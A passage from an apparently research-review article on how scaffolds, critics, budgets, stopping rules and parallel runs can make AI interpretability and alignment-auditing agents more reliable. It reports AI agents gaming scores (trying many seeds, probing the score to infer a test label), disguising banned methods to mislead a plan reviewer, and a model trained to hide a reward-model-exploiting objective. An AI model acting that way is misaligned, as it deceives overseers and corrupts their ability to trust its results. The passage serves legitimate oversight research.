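However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Like Song's earlier study, this is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

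*Hard2Verify* (2025) also shows that a critic must be capable as well as different from the model it checks. When models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard to spot.

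Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared mistakes would also affect any vote among parallel investigations.

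*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared mistakes on other tasks. Accurate models, which a designer would want as critics, shared more of them.

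None of these comparisons between model families used interpretability research. Researchers could test critics directly on both sound notebooks and notebooks with planted faults, such as an ablation at the wrong point in the attention layer, a missing control, or a conclusion that covers more text than the experiments tested.

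## Experiment budgets, stopping rules and parallel investigations

Even when a critic can object to weak tests, the investigator usually decides how many experiments to run on each idea and when to stop. An agent fixated on one hypothesis may use all its experiments to test it, or stop at the first encouraging result. A scaffold can take over these decisions by counting experiments and enforcing limits in code.

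### Four ways to use a budget

Suppose the agent has 40 experiments with which to explain the example head.

| Rule | Example | Error it mainly targets | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per hypothesis | At most 8 experiments on the recent-name account before the agent must test another | Fixation | The agent drops a correct account too early, or the last account it reaches becomes the answer by default |
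| Minimum before a conclusion | No final explanation before 20 completed experiments | Fixation | The agent pads the count with easy tests or adds doubtful findings |
| Reserved share | 12 of the 40 experiments go to rival accounts and control conditions | Confirmation-seeking and overclaiming | The agent spends the share on rivals that were never plausible |
| Division among independent runs | 4 agents get 10 experiments each and can't see each other's work | Fixation | Each run is too short, or all of them make the same mistake |

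A cap does the most harm at the end of an investigation. HyVE allows three rounds of hypotheses and keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation even if none has survived, so a reader who misses the word "tentative" will mistake a failed or barely tested idea for a finding. Crashed code should not count towards the cap. HyVE's code failed 48% of the time with GPT-5.4. If crashes are independent, a cap of three attempts would discard about 11% of hypotheses (0.48³) without testing them.

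In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues keep prompting the agent until it has generated 25,000 tokens, and each prompt tells it to go on searching even if it is certain that it has found the planted behaviour. This prevents the agent from stopping early. However, its instructions also encourage it to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many, even though each target has only one planted behaviour. In an interpretability report, the extra candidates would be overclaims unless the scaffold labelled them as unconfirmed.

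The same instructions set out something like a reserved share of messages for comparisons. For each promising hypothesis, the agent should try the suspected trigger, a close neighbour that differs in one respect, an unrelated example from the same category, and a neutral baseline. An agent that did this would use three of every four messages on comparisons. A scaffold could enforce this by counting only experiments for which the favoured hypothesis and a rival predict different results.

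Dividing the budget among m independent runs, each with probability p of finding the right explanation, gives

chance that at least one run succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If one agent with 40 experiments explains the head correctly 30% of the time, ten agents with 4 experiments each match it when each has about a 3.5% chance of being right, provided someone can tell which of them is right. But 4 experiments may be too few to find anything, since Haklay and colleagues' agent needed about 14 tool calls per component.

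### Stopping when the result looks good

A stopping rule determines when an investigation ends. A scaffold can let the agent decide when to stop, as Haklay and colleagues' scaffold does, or set a maximum number of rounds, as InterpAgent does. It can also base the decision on the strength of the evidence, but the rule then has to account for how many times the agent checks the evidence.

Suppose the agent ablates a component that does nothing, on five batches of 40 prompts. After each batch it tests all the data so far at the 5% level, and it stops as soon as the result is significant. If xᵢ is the standardised result of batch i alone, the test statistic after k batches is

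zₖ = (x₁ + … + xₖ) / √k

and the agent declares an effect if zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. These tests overlap, because each one includes the earlier batches, so the true figure is lower. For the first two batches it is 5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%, where 1.7% is the chance that both tests pass.

| Tests so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
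|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.2% | 19.3% |

With no limit on the number of batches, the agent would eventually find a significant effect in any inert component.

One remedy comes from clinical trials, where researchers also want to check results early. For five equal batches, Pocock's rule lowers the significance threshold at every check from 0.05 to about 0.016, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. To keep 80% power, the agent must plan for up to about 23% more prompts than a single final test would need. The O'Brien–Fleming rule adds only about 3%, because its threshold is very strict at the first check (p below 0.000005) and relaxes to about 0.041 at the last. Both rules require the scaffold to record the number of checks in advance. POPPER's e-values don't, so they suit an agent that can't predict how many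 tests it will run.

Giving up early on a hypothesis that looks hopeless is safer because it can't create a false positive, though it will sometimes miss a real effect.

### Telling the agent what it has left

An agent may leave much of its budget unspent. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. Its Budget Tracker starts with brief advice on how to behave at different budget levels, then shows the number of calls used and remaining after every tool result. The study tested the tracker with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the BrowseComp questions.

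| Budget Tracker | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches, because the agent ended most runs itself after either settling on an answer or deciding it was stuck. Across three models and three sets of questions, each with a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but others clearly exceed it, and the consistency is encouraging. The study doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the advice.

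Liu and colleagues also tried a form of minimum budget. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, they reminded it that it had budget left and prompted it to explore other sources. The ordinary agent improved and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving past that level. A fuller system, BATS, checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question, then accepts it, keeps investigating it, or switches to another. It switches if it finds a contradiction or has too little budget left to pursue the idea, so it works like a cap on each hypothesis that depends on the evidence.

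An agent may exceed its budget even when it knows the limit. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong models often exceeded a hard spending limit, even with feedback after every tool call, because they repeated failed calls and explored unproductively. The scaffold therefore has to enforce the limit itself. It should also tell the agent how many calls remain. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares prompts that do this with prompts that give only the price per call, the total budget and the number of calls made so far. Given only a price of $50 per call, a $10,000 budget and 40 calls made, the model would have to work out that it has 160 calls left, and it could make a mistake.

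None of these tasks involves interpretability research, and a web question has a definite answer that the agent can often check. An agent studying an attention head might use extra calls to collect more sentences that fit the template it already favours.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known attempt to counter fixation with parallel runs comes from Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025). The paper introduced three agents for alignment audits, which are searches for unwanted behaviours or goals in a model. One agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another holds hundreds of conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. The third, the investigator, runs long, open-ended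 investigations.

Anthropic tested the investigator on a game it had first given to human researchers. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective involving reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to imitate human judgement. Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate. It trained the target on generated documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The target also exploited biases outside those 47, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. Anthropic also trained it never to reveal this objective.

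Four human teams investigated the target without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the documents about reward models in the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to that data, failed. The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, and found a feature that was most active on the documents about reward models.

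Ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found those documents equally well when the query mentioned AI models with concerning behaviours. When the query was an omelette recipe to which the target had added chocolate, it returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the target wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the target to add chocolate.

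The investigator had similar tools for chat, data search and interpretability. Boyer (2025) writes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes with the same title as the report, that the investigator seemed to need either semantic search or the interpretability tools to succeed, and that each run took 3 to 8 hours. It found the root cause in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13%. Boyer adds that the investigator was far less successful when its interpretability tools drew on all three of the target's training datasets, although the decisive documents were in only one of them. Anthropic also developed the agent on this same game, so even 13% may overstate its ability.

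Anthropic found that the investigator agent struggled with fixation. Even in a successful run that Anthropic published, the agent wrongly attributed the target's behaviour to a commercial bias from reward-model training at turn 30. It did not correct this hypothesis until turn 132, after it first searched the training data at turn 126 and found references to a fictional study.

The agent then continued to turn 781 and began to overclaim. In its final report, it stated with 95% confidence that fabricated material from many fields had caused more than 139 behaviours. Anthropic had taught the target 52 biases, and the agent's list included the promotion of bottled water twice. But if the agent had stopped at turn 132, it would have missed documents describing at least 25 more behaviours, which it found at turn 606. A better rule might have let it keep collecting behaviours but required a new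 test for any change to the diagnosis.

### From 13% to 42%

To counter fixation, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent merge their findings. This raised the solve rate from 13% to 42%. According to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports.

The improvement doesn't show that any investigator became less fixated. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that ten independent runs include at least one success is

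1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

At the lower figure of 10% per run, the chance that at least one run is correct is still 65%. It is reasonable to treat the runs as independent, because they all study one target from the same starting point without seeing each other's work, and the 13% already reflects how often a run gets stuck. The merging agent therefore did considerably worse than a judge who could always recognise a correct report. Such a judge would need only four runs to reach 43%.

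The ten reports contain this many correct ones:

| Correct reports among ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 37% | 25% | 13% |

The correct diagnosis would almost never have a majority. But if the merging agent simply picked the most common diagnosis, and no two wrong reports agreed, it would be right whenever at least two reports were correct, which would happen 38% of the time. When only one report was correct, it would be right one time in ten, which adds another 4% for a total of 42%. The exact match with Anthropic's result is probably a coincidence, since fixated agents may well repeat one another's mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that a merging agent could reach a 42% solve rate without much insight.

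The calculation requires the success rate on a single target, not an average over many. The AuditBench agent with ordinary chat access succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall, and at that rate ten runs would almost always include a success. But on one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs, so ten runs would include a success only about 48% of the time. With a tool that generated varied text for the model to complete, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Parallel runs are a poor substitute for a tool that produces the missing evidence, though this tool also used extra computation.

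### How a merging agent can recognise the right report

The merging agent usually has at most one or two correct reports among ten, and the wrong ones may be written just as confidently. It can tell them apart by checking whether each diagnosis explains the behaviours described in the other reports. A commercial bias would explain why the target promotes bottled water and savings accounts, but not why it puts atomic numbers in brackets after the names of elements. Having learned from documents about reward-model biases could explain all of these behaviours. The agent could then look in the documents for a bias that no report mentions and test whether the target exploits it.

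The merging agent needs tools to do this. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents that check factual claims each reviewed another agent's verdicts alongside their own, and the reviewed verdicts were more accurate than either agent's alone. Accuracy was about the same whether the weaker agent reviewed the stronger one or the reverse, which suggests that the agents were limited more by the available evidence than by their judgement. A merging agent that can only read reports has little chance of finding the right answer in the 25% of cases where none of the ten is correct.

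Merging can also lose a finding, as when the agent in Treutlein and colleagues' audit left two models' sabotage out of its overall report.

An agent that inherits findings can also fixate on them. In one AuditBench condition, the investigator could read 50 summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had held with the same target. Sheshadri and colleagues found that runs that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as runs without access to them, and half of the runs that read them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. With access to the summaries, the investigator detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37, down from 60). Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's default scenarios focus on sabotage, so summaries from ten general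 investigators might mislead less.

Designers also have to decide whether agents share findings before they finish. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes parallel workers that share a budget of research cycles and exchange conclusions after each cycle. The scaffold can periodically archive and clear the workers' histories so that old context doesn't bias later work, carrying only the best program forward. The system picks that program by its search score, but an interpretability scaffold would first need a reliable way to score explanations.

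In a 2026 security experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find software vulnerabilities and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. Agents that share a forum can still converge on similar ideas. Blockchain News reports that nine Anthropic agents did so unless they had different starting directions.

### A compute-matched comparison

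Ten investigations of 3 to 8 hours take 30 to 80 hours of agent time before merging begins, so comparing the merged result with a single run is unfair. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) made a fairer comparison by roughly matching the number of calls. Its agents made about 13 to 28 calls per design target, while a simpler search method made 128. When limited to 26 calls, the simpler method produced designs that passed a held-out check at a rate of 0.107, compared with 0.367 for the agents' designs. The number of calls therefore did not explain the agents' advantage.

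For the hidden-objective game, each of the following designs should get the same total number of tokens.

| Design | What its solve rate would measure |
|---|---|
| One long run | The effect of more time without a fresh start |
| Separate runs, with credit if any report is correct | The most that extra attempts could achieve with a perfect judge |
| Ten runs, then an agent that can only read the reports and choose one | How well an agent recognises a correct report |
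| Ten runs, then an agent with the investigator's tools | The combined effect of choosing and investigating further |
| The same, but with ten reports that are all wrong | Whether the agent can assemble the answer from partial clues |

If the merging agent solved the game about 13% of the time when all ten reports were wrong, its gain would come from having more attempts to choose from. A much higher rate would mean that the agent combines clues or avoids ideas that have already failed. Anthropic may be able to check this without new investigations, by grading the ten reports behind each merged result and comparing the agent's success rate when at least one report was correct with its rate when none were.

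Determining whether individual runs stay fixated on their opening hypotheses requires a separate process measure, such as the turn at which each run first tests an alternative.

Detecting a difference as large as 13% versus 42% takes about 34 attempts per design, by the formula for comparing two success rates. If each attempt uses ten fresh reports, a single merging design requires 340 investigations. Drawing the reports at random from a smaller pool would save most of that work, but attempts that share reports aren't independent, so the researchers would need more attempts.

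## Combining the remedies, and what fixed procedures cost

A scaffold that combines several remedies has to apply them in a workable order. The agent needs its list of rivals before it can write a plan, and the scaffold must lock that plan before it releases the test prompts. One possible protocol is:

```
explore freely, logging every experiment
list rival hypotheses; merge any that never predict different results
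repeat up to 3 times:
    write plan: each rival's predictions, tests, controls, pass criteria
    lock this version of the plan
    critic reads plan and code, and approves or objects
    stop repeating if approved
if no version was approved: report "untested" and end
release unseen prompts
run the controls, then the main tests
apply the pass criteria in code: supported, refuted or unresolved
report every verdict, failed test, crashed run and test not run
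```

The agent can return to the list of rivals after a failed test, but it then needs a new plan and new prompts.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* also recommends that failed and incomplete experiments stay visible to human reviewers. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a harness with a similar aim. Its agent runs experiments and uses tools as usual, but manages its hypotheses, evidence and beliefs through an explicit record that a person can trace.

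### The record for the example head

The results below are invented.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 1 head, 31 sentences, 1 crashed run |
| Rivals | A: the head attends to the previous token, and the model uses its output mainly to continue repeated text. B: it attends to the most recent name. C: it attends to the previous token in short sentences and the first token in long ones. D: it attends to the previous token, but the model doesn't use its output |
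| Plan, version 1 | Attention on 200 unseen sentences: pass at 172. Ablation on 200 repeated sequences: pass if the 95% interval for the fall in probability is entirely above 0.05 |
| Review | Objection: ablating almost any head might pass the second test |
| Plan, version 2 | Adds 39 random heads, of which at most one may do as much damage. Adds ordinary sentences, on which the fall must stay below 0.02. Approved |
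| Controls | Random heads: 0 of 39 did as much damage. Ordinary sentences: fall of 0.06 |
| Main tests | Attention: 183 of 200. Ablation: fall of 0.09, interval 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Decision | Supported: the head attends to the previous token, and the model uses its output on repeated text. Refuted: "mainly" in A, and all of B, C and D |
| Report | Failed: the control on ordinary sentences. Crashed: 1 run. Not run: ablation together with possible backup heads |

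The final explanation is narrower than the one the agent set out to prove, and a reader can see which experiment narrowed it.

### How the remedies interfere

A tight budget can make the controls useless. Version 2 of the plan needs 39 ablations of random heads, which would use nearly all of a 40-experiment budget. Suppose exploration has left the agent with 12 ablations, one for the example head and 11 for random heads. With so few random heads, the example head can't pass at the 5% level whatever the result. Passing is possible only with at least 19. The scaffold should therefore set aside experiments for the controls before exploration begins. How far the budget goes also depends on whether the scaffold counts tool calls or individual ablations, because one call can ablate all 39 heads in a loop.

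A strict critic can push the agent towards trivial predictions. Suppose the critic wrongly objects to 20% of sound claims, and a plan passes only if the critic approves every claim. If the objections are independent, a plan with one sound claim passes 80% of the time, while a plan with four passes 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. An agent that revises until it gets approval will learn to make predictions like "ablating this head changes the output", which are hard to fault but nearly worthless. The critic should therefore also reject any plan in which all the rival hypotheses predict the same results.

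Agents may also tailor their plans to the reviewer. In the August 2026 Anthropic study with frozen plans, Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating. In 8 of these, the agent tried to mislead the plan reviewer by disguising a banned method. None of those 8 reached the top three on the study's leaderboard.

A locked plan can preserve a poor choice of rival hypotheses. If every hypothesis about the informal French feature mentions technology, the agent may draw all its test prompts from technical forums. The favoured description then passes on fresh data, and the lock makes the result look more rigorous than it is. The scaffold can reduce this risk by reserving a few prompts for topics that none of the hypotheses cover, such as chatty French about cooking. If the results on those prompts are surprising, the agent should reopen the list of hypotheses.

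### Compliance in form

An agent complies only in form when its record contains every required item but the results don't affect its conclusion. The direct check is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* did this with multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. In one run, the researchers asked the agent which gene identifies a type of blood-vessel cell, but they had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

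Across three Claude models, 95% of answers were correct with the data and 83% were correct without it. The researchers counted an answer as grounded only if it was correct, the agent reacted when they removed the evidence, and the agent followed the evidence when they reversed it. Only 41% of answers met this standard. When the evidence was missing, agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't determine the answer, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

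The forced choice explains part of this. When the researchers added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents' credit for the original answer after the evidence was gone fell by more than half, and their accuracy on intact data didn't change. This is a good reason to include "unresolved" among the protocol's verdicts. The extra option didn't help when the evidence pointed to a different answer.

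A researcher could run the same check on an interpretability agent by swapping the example head's ablation results with those of an inert head before the agent sees them. Code applies the pass criteria, so the verdict would change automatically, and the researcher would learn more from whether the written explanation and the agent's next experiment also change. The researcher also needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as reordering the prompts, which should change nothing. In the gene study, 98% of answers stayed the same after harmless edits, the same share as when the run was repeated without edits.

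Another check compares the structure of the agent's reasoning with and without the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues turned each record into a graph by linking every labelled step to the steps it depended on. In 71% of records the agent never updated a belief, and in only 7% did it use several independent tests to assess one hypothesis. If a scaffold adds four hypotheses to the graph but no links from them to tests, the agent has only listed them to satisfy the scaffold. Links alone aren't conclusive, since an agent can mention a result without using it, so this check works best alongside tests that change the evidence.

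### Anthropic's automated researchers

Evidence that a fixed procedure can do harm comes from an April 2026 study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

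PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, on data about which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents worked separately but shared findings through a forum.

The study does report that prescribed workflows often reduced performance. The workflow was to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. Agents given this workflow did worse than agents without one, because it pushed them into full training runs on ideas that rested on untested assumptions. Agents without a workflow first tested those assumptions with little compute. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that too much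 structure hurt the agents' progress "badly". The study itself presents the finding more cautiously, among lessons from development logs that were "not validated at full scale", and gives no figures for it.

Committing to ideas in advance also worked poorly. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas before the work began, many clustered in a few areas, and agents wasted computation on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early bad results. Locking a plan too early could have the same effect, so the protocol does not restrict exploration.

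The study also found that varied starting directions kept agents from converging on the same ideas. The researchers gave each of nine agents a different vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and compared them with nine agents that had none. The undirected agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training. They still nearly tripled the human score, but the directed team improved faster and finished higher. The agents in each team shared their findings, so the comparison is closer to one of two runs than of eighteen.

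The August study complicates both findings. Chen and colleagues required a frozen description and an approved program before every training run, and their agents still beat the best human proposals on all seven problems for which the study collected them. The study didn't test the same agents without these requirements, so it's unknown how much, if at all, the requirements lowered performance. The variety of the agents' ideas also didn't correlate with their scores, and giving five agents different human-written directions didn't help. This may differ from the April result because the April directions were vague, while these were specific ideas that each agent had to implement first.

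### Why an automatic score matters

The April agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and received a score each time, so they quickly found out when an idea was bad, however they had arrived at it. An agent explaining a circuit in a naturally trained model gets no such feedback. It can discover its mistakes only through its own experiments, so a scaffold that leaves it free to skip them also removes its only way to catch errors. Claude Code, for example, matched HyVE's task accuracy while often skipping causal interventions.

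Even a good automatic score can mislead. Some of the April agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. One changed its prediction for a single test example and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. When it tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation", so the April result is weak evidence against requiring controls in interpretability.

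It is better evidence against dictating the order of an agent's exploratory work. Goodfire similarly says, from its own experience with interpretability agents, that the most ambitious research questions can't be reduced to a checklist and that an agent needs to follow surprising leads.

### Tokens and review time

The April study's 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the training runs. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At rates like these, human review can easily cost more than the investigation.

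Suppose 100 investigations take three agent-hours each, for a total of $1,200, and a person spends 20 minutes reviewing each report, for a total of $5,000. If the combined protocol doubles the agents' cost, it pays for itself once it saves about five minutes of review per report. A clear list of verdicts and missing tests might save that much, but a record of three plan versions, 40 ablations and a dispute with a critic could just as easily make the review longer.

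Critics also create more review work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using agents for economic theory, describes a verifier that raised false alarms, which a person had to separate from its real objections. The paper also warns that a claim isn't proven just because the verifier failed to refute it.

Using more tokens also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In Haklay and colleagues' replication of published circuits, a single model call per component did about as well as a full agent.

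### True findings that fail

Each gate also rejects some true findings, and these losses compound. Suppose the critic approves 80% of sound plans, and a true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests. Then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of true findings pass all three gates. Adding a third such test lowers this to 41%.

Work on other kinds of checking suggests that such losses are common. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied systems that look for invented references in scientific papers. A harness that flagged a reference when any database lookup failed caught 97–99% of the invented ones, compared with 82% for a cautious set of rules. But it also flagged 43–48% of real references, compared with 5% for the cautious rules. The harness's rule caused this increase, not the model. Some lookups failed only because a database was unavailable, and flagging a reference for that reason is like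 counting a crashed ablation as a refutation.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing computer-chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict was the most effective change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons overseer models gave for rejecting correct work. Even when the overseers could tell which answer each piece of evidence described, about half of their 342 wrong rejections treated "not proven" as "wrong". HyVE's instruction to prefer "refute" after an ambiguous result builds in the same mistake, which an "unresolved" verdict avoids.

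*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that model-based graders usually lean towards accepting answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A different grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Designers therefore have to measure both error rates rather than assume that a grader is lenient or strict.

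The effect of a structured procedure also varies by model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a structured prompt cut the false share of GPT-5.5's objections to sound astrophysics papers from 8.7% to 3.4%, but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. This share can rise even when a model makes fewer false objections. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's false objections fell from 12 to 9, but their share rose because its total objections fell from 131 to 69.

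Some over-rejection is easy to find. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs to check other agents' work, and programs that rejected everything produced 88–96% of the false rejections. A designer should therefore test each gate on components whose role is already known, such as those in compiled models, to confirm that it accepts at least some true explanations before using it on unknown components.

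### Will stronger backbones make scaffolds unnecessary?

Goodfire expects many of its agents' faults to disappear as models improve. The best recent evidence for this view comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The best scaffold raised a weaker model's score by 0.42, to 0.91, but the gains shrank as the target model became stronger. With strong target models, scaffolds had to intervene selectively to avoid disrupting behaviour that was already correct. GPT-5 succeeded at the Blicket game without being required to list hypotheses, which is consistent with this.

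In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ran a small model (1.7 billion parameters) inside a scaffold that combined solutions from many calls. It solved 43.6% of competition mathematics problems using 85 calls. They then trained the same model on records of those runs to attempt the whole procedure in one pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

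They also prove a limit for a simpler task, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. With a scaffold that keeps a list of visited points and chooses the next question, the model only has to answer whether one point links directly to another. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every case of this task by itself, even with a short chain of reasoning. This suggests that a scaffold's external memory adds something practice alone can't replace. However, a longer chain of reasoning also closed the gap in their arithmetic experiments, and a modern agent can keep its own notes, so the proof doesn't show that such an agent needs an imposed procedure.

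The stronger evidence against the optimistic view is that newer models still make these errors. On the gene questions, 35% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers and 33% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were grounded in the data, compared with 56% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Six agents are too few to show that capability makes the problem worse, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing. When the researchers required an explicit statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. In Liu's simulated investment study, a stated pass criterion removed most of Claude Opus 5.5's false positives, so at least one simple remedy still helps a recent model considerably.

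A remedy that doesn't work with a weaker model can also start to work with a stronger one. For example, the prompts that asked for tests that could refute a hypothesis improved results mainly in models that reasoned before answering.

Whether a remedy stays useful as models improve probably depends on the remedy. Reminders to list rival explanations or look for refuting evidence supply a habit that a better model could acquire. A locked plan and hidden test prompts also give the reader evidence about how the agent reached its conclusion. Even a very capable agent can't show by its word alone that it made a prediction before seeing the result.
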